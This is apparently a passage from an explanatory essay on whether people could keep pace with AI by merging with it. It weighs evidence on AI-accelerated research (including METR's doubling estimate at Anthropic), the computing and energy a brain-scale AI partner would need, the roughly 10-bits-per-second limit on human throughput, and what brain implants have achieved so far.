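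Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to doing research alone. According to OpenAI's internal records, which he cites, its models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their reliability fell to 80 percent on tasks of about 15 minutes. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was 80 percent reliable on three-hour tasks in a standard coding benchmark. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, but an AI that needs human help with research several times a day cannot yet build its successor alone.

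AI could speed up human researchers before it can do research on its own, so an intelligence explosion does not require full autonomy at the start. It depends on how much each gain in AI ability raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate the gain needed using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which implies that efficiency grows in proportion to effort. They also estimated how much gains in algorithmic efficiency raise the ECI. They calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

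To estimate the productivity gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding tools had no clear effect on productivity, while Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of roughly 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold over that period.

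Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, so the true figure may be below 9 percent. The threshold is also uncertain. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, and putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the present feedback might already exceed. They also expect each point to become worth more as models improve. Naam is more pessimistic and estimates that the feedback has a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Neither calculation supports a claim that the explosion has begun, but the feedback could be far below the threshold or almost at it.

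The most detailed evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, and that METR took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

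The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

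Anthropic's own published estimates of the speed-up had been rising gradually. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same document called it plausible that the factor was already above 2. The system card, or technical document, released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more without claiming a sustained doubling, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early-warning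 threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Measuring a speed-up is easier than finding its cause. METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not accelerate, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions skeptics who reply that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Both could be true, because METR's finding concerns the chips that train models, and a lab can also use chips to run experiments and AI assistants.

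Staff opinion does not help much. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. But a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast still waits for experiments to finish. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Cunningham and colleagues' fourfold figure has the same weakness.

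The largest problem is that outsiders cannot check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes checking harder but says publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it has little confidence in its current view.

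METR's doubling is compatible with the calculation that puts feedback below the threshold. If each gain in AI leads to another 0.6 times as large (the ratio of 9 percent to 15 percent), the total effect is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, which adds up to 2.5 times the original gain. Feedback of that strength can more than double the pace of progress without causing an explosion. We would have evidence of an explosion only if the pace kept rising after the growth of chips and staff had leveled off, and no company has run that experiment.

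The doubling weakens one part of the skeptical case. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, part of Naam's September argument was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. It now shows some sign of accelerating, at least inside one company. The same essay describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's result doesn't contradict that finding, since progress can speed up for a while even as each further step takes more effort.

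### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even an intelligence explosion might not produce the kind of superintelligence that merging assumes, because AI could improve rapidly only at the tasks that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" abilities from the "broad" ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A program can measure within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, but nobody can check so quickly whether a plan for a hospital is wise. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also disputes the inference that automating AI research would soon lead to general superintelligence.

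Some improvements also reach a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. If training has two equally costly stages and AI makes one of them free, training costs half as much, and further work on that stage saves nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve whatever limits it.

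The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to be less of an obstacle than this suggests. He argues that it resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years, because both reward persistence in working through many ideas that are easy to try. His comparison works best for research that a computer can grade. It applies less well to choosing which problems to pursue, a skill that Cunningham and colleagues call "taste" and regard as a possible weakness of AI systems that do research.

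Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Software that doubled in efficiency every year, at a constant rate, would still improve a thousandfold in ten years. The introduction to Naam's essay predicts that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not its progress explodes. Naam himself says that narrow superintelligence already exists in games such as chess and Go. Doubting an explosion is therefore a poor reason to think that AI won't surpass human intelligence.

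How quickly an explosion could happen depends on both the strength of the feedback and the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). The same feedback produces a slow takeoff if each cycle lasts a year and a fast one if it lasts a day. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI pulling far ahead of everyone in weeks or hours. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so a loop that needed a new training run for every generation would be much slower than Yudkowsky imagined. An AI that could rewrite itself without retraining might avoid this delay. On Yudkowsky's timescale, people could keep up by merging with AI only if the link already existed when the explosion began.

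## The computing power and energy required

A superintelligent AI would need chips and electricity, and so would every link between it and a person. The total power required is the number of minds multiplied by the operations per second each mind needs and the energy each operation uses. Estimates of the operations per second each mind needs differ by a factor of more than a million, so writers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the world could supply what merging would need.

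### The physical minimum

Physics sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before, it must give off at least kT ln 2 joules of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. This is Landauer's limit, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

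Today's computers use far more energy than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and drawing 1.9 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At its peak, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that suits AI, so each operation uses roughly 10⁻¹² joules, some 300 million times the limit for one bit. Only part of that gap is waste, because a single operation erases many bits. But the laws of physics allow a computer that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on far less than a kilowatt.

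That is a point about possibility, and it says little about cost. The limit doesn't tell anyone how to build such a computer, and a computer could in principle avoid the limit by never erasing anything. It doesn't even settle how efficient the brain is, as figures from Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, show. In one simple model, a neuron loses about one bit each time it fires. If 100 billion neurons each fired once a second, the minimum power would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain would look wasteful by a factor of tens of billions. But simulating a single synapse in full electrical detail could take 1.2 million operations a second, and the brain's power allows each synapse only about 8 million erasures. A computer that erased ten bits per operation could not run that simulation on the brain's power, so by this comparison the synapse looks remarkably efficient. (These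 figures correct Sandberg's value for the limit, which is less than half of what the formula gives.)

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second is based on 200 transactions a second per connection. That rate is far too high if a transaction is the arrival of a spike. Sandberg cites a calculation that neurons firing more than about three times a second on average would use more energy than the brain has. At one spike a second, the brain's hundred trillion connections would handle only 10¹⁴ transactions a second. But modeling each transaction might take 10 or 100 operations, which would bring the total back to 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶. Kurzweil's figure could therefore be about right even if his firing rate is wrong. According to Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurzweil also thought that simulating every synapse would take a thousand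 times more operations. The 10¹⁶ figure is for a computer that does the same jobs as each brain region without copying its parts.

The most thorough estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

| Method | How it works | What Carlsmith concluded |
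|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Work out the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second is plausibly enough |
| Functional | Take a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do, such as the visual cortex, and scale up | Weak evidence that the range above is not much too low |
| Limit | Divide the brain's energy budget by Landauer's limit | The requirement is unlikely to exceed this bound, though the method is not airtight |
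| Communication | Infer computing from how fast the brain moves signals around | Possibly informative, but he did not vet it |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that it would require more than 10²¹. He says neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that his choice of experts may have favored low numbers. His figures assume plentiful memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

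If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a single H100 chip does about as many operations per second as a brain. To think like a person, the chip would also need the right software, and training that software takes far more computing than running it.

### Whether AI must pay the brain's costs

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, making it 10¹² times as energy-efficient as a computer. Computers would need about 40 doublings in efficiency to match it, which would take about 120 years at three years per doubling.

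Sandberg worked backward from Krauss's figure of 10 TW. Computers then in use needed about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Of the estimates of the brain that Sandberg had collected, the only one near that number assumed far more computing elements than neurons, possibly down to single protein molecules. He also noted that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut Krauss's 120 years to 63. With the AI hardware of 2025, the same number of operations a second would take about 400 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), less than the largest data centers now use. The comparison is rough, because AI chips do simpler arithmetic than many other computers and rarely run at their peak, but 10 TW still looks far too high.

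Sandberg's main objection is that an AI need not do a task the way a brain does. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds. Even a simulation of neurons can leave out detail. A standard model of a neuron's electrical behavior takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, and a simpler one by Izhikevich takes 13. Special-purpose chips could save another factor of 10 or 100. The brain's existence shows only that a system can be as efficient as a brain, and Sandberg allows that other systems could need far more or far less energy for the same tasks.

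In training, AI has turned out to need more computation than the brain. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need some 16,000 years to match that, or about 500 times the first 30 years of a person's life. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the ratio falls to about five. However, many people can share one trained model, while each person has to learn separately.

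### What the world has built

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at an estimated 1,037 MW as of November 2026. Colossus 2, owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, is second at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. About 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the two sites could be wrong. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

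These sites have grown faster in computing power than in electrical power. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while by its figures electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that computing per watt has improved by a little over 40 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. That total includes cooling, networking and other equipment, which more than doubles the power the chips draw alone.

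AI still accounts for a small share of the world's electricity use. Data centers of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.5 percent of world demand, which was 31,779 TWh according to figures from the think tank Ember cited in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand.

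Large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Together, five of these companies now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production.

Computing capacity takes time to build even when money is available. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need is scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least through 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, straining supply. Some American developers plan to build their own gas plants rather than wait for grid connections, but to serve a data center reliably they must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it demands. Companies can also no longer fund all this construction themselves, so it depends on investors' confidence. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make the fastest growth scenarios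 less likely before 2030, but it thinks growth could exceed its projections afterward.

### Testing a skeptical forecast

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in detail that hardware would hold AI back. They estimated a 0.4 percent chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 within 15 years. Allowing for great uncertainty about how much computing AI would need, they gave a 16 percent chance that it would become cheap enough to run.

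Their hardware assumption has held up well so far. A hundredfold gain in 15 years works out to about 36 percent a year, and the recent rate is just over 40 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's use of the brain as a guide to what AI needs looks weaker. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computers could perform at most about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations a second in total. If a useful mind took 10²⁰, OpenAI could have run only 17 of them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and the other half to serve around one billion people. This shows that AI can be widely useful on a tiny fraction of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for a brain. It doesn't refute them, because chatbots cannot yet do every job and the estimate's range of uncertainty extends down to 10¹⁶.

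They also gave a 46 percent chance that industry would massively expand the production of chips and power, if the earlier steps succeeded. They thought this would be easy if AI needed around 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Investment has since surged, and the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The shortages of memory and turbines, the kind of obstacle they had in mind, have not stopped the expansion.

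The 0.4 percent estimate is not the chance of merging, because it also requires cheap robots and no derailment by war, regulation or pandemics. Its price limit would exclude a superintelligence that cost millions of dollars an hour, even though such a system could still leave people behind.

### A partner for every person

Suppose everyone alive had a personal AI partner that never switched off, and each partner drew 1 kilowatt, including cooling and other overheads. That is roughly what an H100 chip needs, so each partner would do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. Eight billion partners would draw 8 TW, while the same number of human brains, at 20 watts each, use about 160 GW. The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.6 TW, so the partners would need more than twice all the electricity people now use.

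The table also covers a partner that runs on 10 watts and a case where only a million people have a partner. It bases construction costs on Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, which Epoch AI describes as a $500 billion initiative that should exceed 9 GW by 2029. That is about $55 billion per gigawatt.

| People with a partner | Power each | Total power | Share of world electricity in 2025 | Construction cost |
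|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 kilowatt | 8 TW | 220 percent | $440 trillion |
| 8 billion | 10 watts | 80 GW | 2.2 percent | $4.4 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 kilowatt | 1 GW | 0.03 percent | $55 billion |
| 1 million | 10 watts | 10 MW | 0.0003 percent | $550 million |

At the 2026 rate of investment, building the 8 TW system would take more than 600 years, and the 80 GW system about six. Powering the smaller system is also feasible. It would need about 700 TWh of electricity a year, and Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that world demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025. A single site the size of New Carlisle could power 1-kilowatt partners for a million people.

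The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, each partner would need 100 kilowatts and the whole system 800 TW. If each 1-kilowatt partner worked for only an hour a day, and people spread their use evenly around the clock, the total would fall from 8 TW to about 330 GW, or 9 percent of world electricity. OpenAI's service averages about 1 watt per user, since half of its 1.9 GW serves a billion people who mostly use it occasionally.

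On 2025 hardware, 10 watts would power only about 10¹³ operations a second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If computing per watt kept improving by 40 percent a year, 10 watts would power 10¹⁵ after about 14 years, around 2040. That would be before Kurzweil's date of 2045, but the trend may not last that long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, one of whom has a doctorate in semiconductor physics, warned that the energy efficiency of transistors was approaching well-understood physical limits.

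Better software would help sooner. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, thanks to better software and hardware. At that rate, a task that took a kilowatt would need only 10 watts two years later. But people are also giving AI more demanding tasks. Making video or running an AI agent on a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. That is why data centers used more electricity in 2025 even though a given task took less energy.

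### Building one superintelligence or linking billions of people

A model needs to be trained only once, but the computing needed to run it grows with the number of users and the hours they spend using it. In an example from Carlsmith, an image-recognition program took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and takes about 10¹⁰ to classify one picture, so training took about a billion times as much computing as a single use. But if everyone alive used the program once, those uses together would take about eight times as much computing as the training did.

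Training a large language model uses little electricity on a world scale. If the chips achieved a third of their peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 450 gigawatt-hours, less than three weeks of full power at New Carlisle. A run a hundred times larger would take about 45 TWh with the same chips, or 0.14 percent of the world's yearly electricity. It would occupy New Carlisle for five years, so finishing sooner would require several such sites or better chips. Other research adds to the total, since final training runs may account for only a tenth of a lab's research computing. Nobody knows whether a run that large would produce a superintelligence.

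The world could therefore power one superintelligence long before it could give everyone a substantial share of one. Most people would have to accept far less or wait for better chips and software. Waiting may be acceptable to people who want to become more capable or live longer, because they benefit from whatever their own AI partner can do.

Waiting for more efficient chips helps much less if the aim is to keep up with AI systems that have no human attached, because the same chips would make those systems more capable too. If a company gave 1 GW to such an AI, it would use a hundred million times as much power as a 10-watt partner, and that ratio would stay the same however efficient both became. Someone with a small partner could keep up only with access to the larger system's results, and their gain would depend on how much of its output could reach them.

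## How fast a human mind can exchange information

A person can benefit from an AI's output only as fast as they can take it in, and the AI can follow their wishes only as fast as they can express them. Elon Musk thinks people express themselves far too slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's purpose is to build a faster link. On October 30, 2026, he wrote that within a few years the output of Neuralink's first product would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" (*La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, El Español, 2026).

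Musk's argument assumes that people form thoughts much faster than they can say or type them. A direct link to the brain could then let them communicate much faster. But if people form thoughts only about as fast as they talk, the link would mainly spare them the effort of talking.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements from most of a century and estimated human throughput at about 10 bits per second. Human throughput is the rate at which a person's choices settle the outcome of a task. They calculate it as

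I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context, such as the manuscript a typist is copying. Subtracting H(A|C) from H(A) removes variation that has nothing to do with the task. For example, whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the text, so it adds no information.

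An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English text carries about one bit per character, compared with the five needed to choose among 32 equally likely keys, because readers can often guess the next letter. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

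To test whether a typist's fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at a sport in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second while barely using his fingers. He then spent about 7.3 seconds turning the faces, a rate of about 9 bits per second. Meister concludes in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

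Other activities give rates within a factor of about five of the typist's.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
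| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing an object in half a second | 30 to 50 |

The higher values partly reflect how they were calculated. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech includes much of the redundancy that the typing calculation removes. The typing formula gives 13 bits per second for a presenter who speaks 160 words a minute. The reading range is based on the assumption that the eye takes in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, which would be about 20 bits per second. "Ten" is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. Even 50 bits per second is a thousand times slower than a dial-up internet connection.

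The senses can take in information far faster than a person can type it. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so together they can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round the sensory total to 10⁹ bits per second, a hundred million times human throughput. The retina discards much of this before it reaches the brain. They estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, while Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million. Even the lower figure is a million times a typist's rate.

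Zheng and Meister think people misjudge the speed of their thoughts for the same reason they misjudge their eyesight. People see fine detail only within a few degrees of where they are looking, but a scene feels sharp all over because they find detail wherever they look. Thought may work the same way. Ten bits are enough to pick one of about a thousand possible actions or thoughts in the next second. Because any of them is available, it feels as if all of them could happen at once, but they can only happen one after another. Zheng and Meister call this misjudgment the "Musk illusion". They suggest that Musk use a telephone, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

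### Whether people think faster than they act

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they argue that movement control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. For example, someone who trips on a step recovers before making any decision. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the case about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters for anyone who wants to control a robotic body as fluently as their own. It gives little support to Musk's argument, because an AI that helps someone think doesn't need the signals that control their balance.

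The implant company Paradromics uses a different calculation, from Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle considers 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and records them ten times a second. Choosing among ten positions takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so describing a person's posture takes 14 × 10 × 3.32, or about 465 bits per second. Angle argues that the body could express far more than the mind seems to decide. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* uses the same number to argue that the brain must work much faster than 10 bits per second.

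The second argument doesn't follow, because its calculation assumes that every joint can jump to any position, independently of the others, every tenth of a second. Real joints move smoothly and together, so most positions can be predicted from the previous ones. Most positions also make no difference to the task. For example, a person who chooses to reach for a cup doesn't also have to choose the angle of their elbow.

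Angle makes a better argument about experience. In an imaginary carnival game, players throw a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog, making a one-bit choice each time. Someone could play by saying "left" or "right" to a robot, but they would miss the fun of throwing. A device that restores sight or movement may therefore need to carry far more than 10 bits per second, even if the person never makes choices faster than that.

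The mind may contain a faster stream of thought that never shows up in behavior. Every rate in the table was measured from behavior, so none of them would detect it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) treats the size of any such stream as an open question for experiments. Some evidence suggests that it is small. People who face two tasks at once have to delay one, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, although evaluating many at once would be a huge advantage under time pressure.

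Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have kept nearly the same timing, perhaps because muscles have not become faster. Forming intentions orders of magnitude faster than the body can act on them would require timing that brains never evolved. This is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because a brain could in principle do more within each cycle.

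People might also absorb information without noticing. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. If the kittens saw only lines within a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180, a perfect adjustment required log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. Other kinds of unconscious learning may require more.

The weakest point in Zheng and Meister's case is that they cannot explain the limit. The human prefrontal cortex, which helps plan and make decisions, has about a billion neurons, while a realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000. They suspect that laboratory tasks are too simple to reveal what the rest are doing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit, but he also said that nobody really knows why it exists. Until someone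 explains it, it remains possible that people process information internally faster than the limit suggests.

### Recording, decoding and confirming

Jiang argues that people use the word "bandwidth" for three different things. Interface capacity is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate. Decodable information is what software can work out from the recording. Confirmed expression is what the person recognizes, selects and allows to go out as their own message.

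Suppose someone with a speech implant is replying to a friend who canceled dinner. The implant records a thousand neurons, each firing five times a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits, so the recording could hold up to 10,000 bits per second. The software detects from this recording that the words "angry" and "disappointed" are both active in the user's brain. The user chooses "disappointed", and the friend receives only that word.

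More electrodes help a lot at first because they reduce errors and let the software recognize an intention sooner, with fewer steps for the user. Angle accepts that a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do, but a device must record much more from the brain to find those 100 bits. He compares this to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read a license plate but only a few bytes to send the number.

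The gains from a faster device shrink once the device is no longer the slowest part. If forming a choice takes one second and sending it takes another, a device that sends twice as fast cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.5. Even an instant device would only cut it to 1 second. This example leaves out that people can often prepare one choice while carrying out another, which makes the possible gain even smaller.

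A system could go faster by skipping confirmation and sending whatever it decoded. But the brain also activates words that a person is reading, imagining or deliberately holding back. Sending all of these would transmit more information about the user without helping the user say any more than before.

A similar problem applies to signals going into the brain. Jiang argues that uploading a skill by copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain to another's would fail, because the pattern depends on the first pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up learning but wouldn't replace it. Jiang doesn't consider whether a device could write facts and concepts directly into the brain, as a full two-way link with an AI would require.

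### What implants have achieved

Cursor-control tests come closest to measuring how fast a person can send information through an implant. They measure how quickly and accurately someone selects targets on a screen. If 32 targets are equally likely, each correct choice conveys 5 bits, so two correct choices a second amount to 10 bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports Neuralink's claims that people without disabilities average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that several of its paralyzed participants have reached that range.

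In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second by a participant it calls P15, up from 10.39. It said most people without disabilities can't do as well. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that the result comes from the company's own technical publication and that laboratories use different tasks and counting methods.

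Writing and speaking through implants are slower. Zheng and Meister cite academic trials in which software decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute (2021) and attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute (2023). Live in the Future lists a 2026 result of 110 characters a minute from the academic group BrainGate, whose participants typed on a standard keyboard layout. Neuralink claims up to 40 words a minute for participants who match letters to imagined finger movements. For speech, it claims 75 words a minute with 5.8 percent errors, though *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) notes that this is an early result from one participant. El Español reports that the speech prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification yet.

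The table converts written and spoken results to bits with the typist's formula and makes no deduction for errors.

| Test | Reported result | Bits per second | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 | Academic trial |
| Keyboard, 2026 | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 | Academic group |
| Imagined fingers | 40 words a minute | 3.3 | Neuralink |
| Speech, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 | Academic trial |
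| Speech, 2026 | 75 words a minute | 6.3 | Neuralink |
| Cursor, 2026 | 11.32 bits per second | 11.3 | Neuralink |

Accuracy has improved along with speed. According to Live in the Future, the 2023 speech decoder got 23.8 percent of words wrong with a large vocabulary. Zhang et al., in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, reduced the error rate of systems that decode brain signals directly into text from 24.69 percent to 10.22 percent. They measured accuracy on recorded data, so the result doesn't show that anyone can speak faster.

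Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims a much higher rate for the company's implant, more than 200 bits per second, which is 10 to 20 times the rates in human trials by BrainGate and Neuralink. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the auditory cortex and used software to identify the tones. The sheep did not choose what to send, so the test measures how much information the interface can record and the software can decode. The result gives some reason to think that this device could keep up with human speech, which Paradromics puts at about 40 bits per second, but no reason to think that a person could send 200.

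So far, people using implants have reached about the rate that Zheng and Meister predicted. This only weakly supports their limit, because early devices might have reached the same rate for purely technical reasons. A better test would be to keep adding electrodes and see whether throughput levels off. If someone made deliberate choices at several hundred bits per second, their limit would be wrong.

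Words per minute would be a misleading measure for such a test, because AI could raise it enough to fulfill Musk's forecast without anyone thinking faster. Neuralink's engineers have connected their speech system to Grok, Musk's AI, so that a user can silently give an instruction and let the AI operate the computer. If the user thinks "decline politely" and Grok writes a 200-word email, the output is much faster than speech, but the user has supplied only 16 characters, or about 16 bits.

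### What a perfect link could speed up

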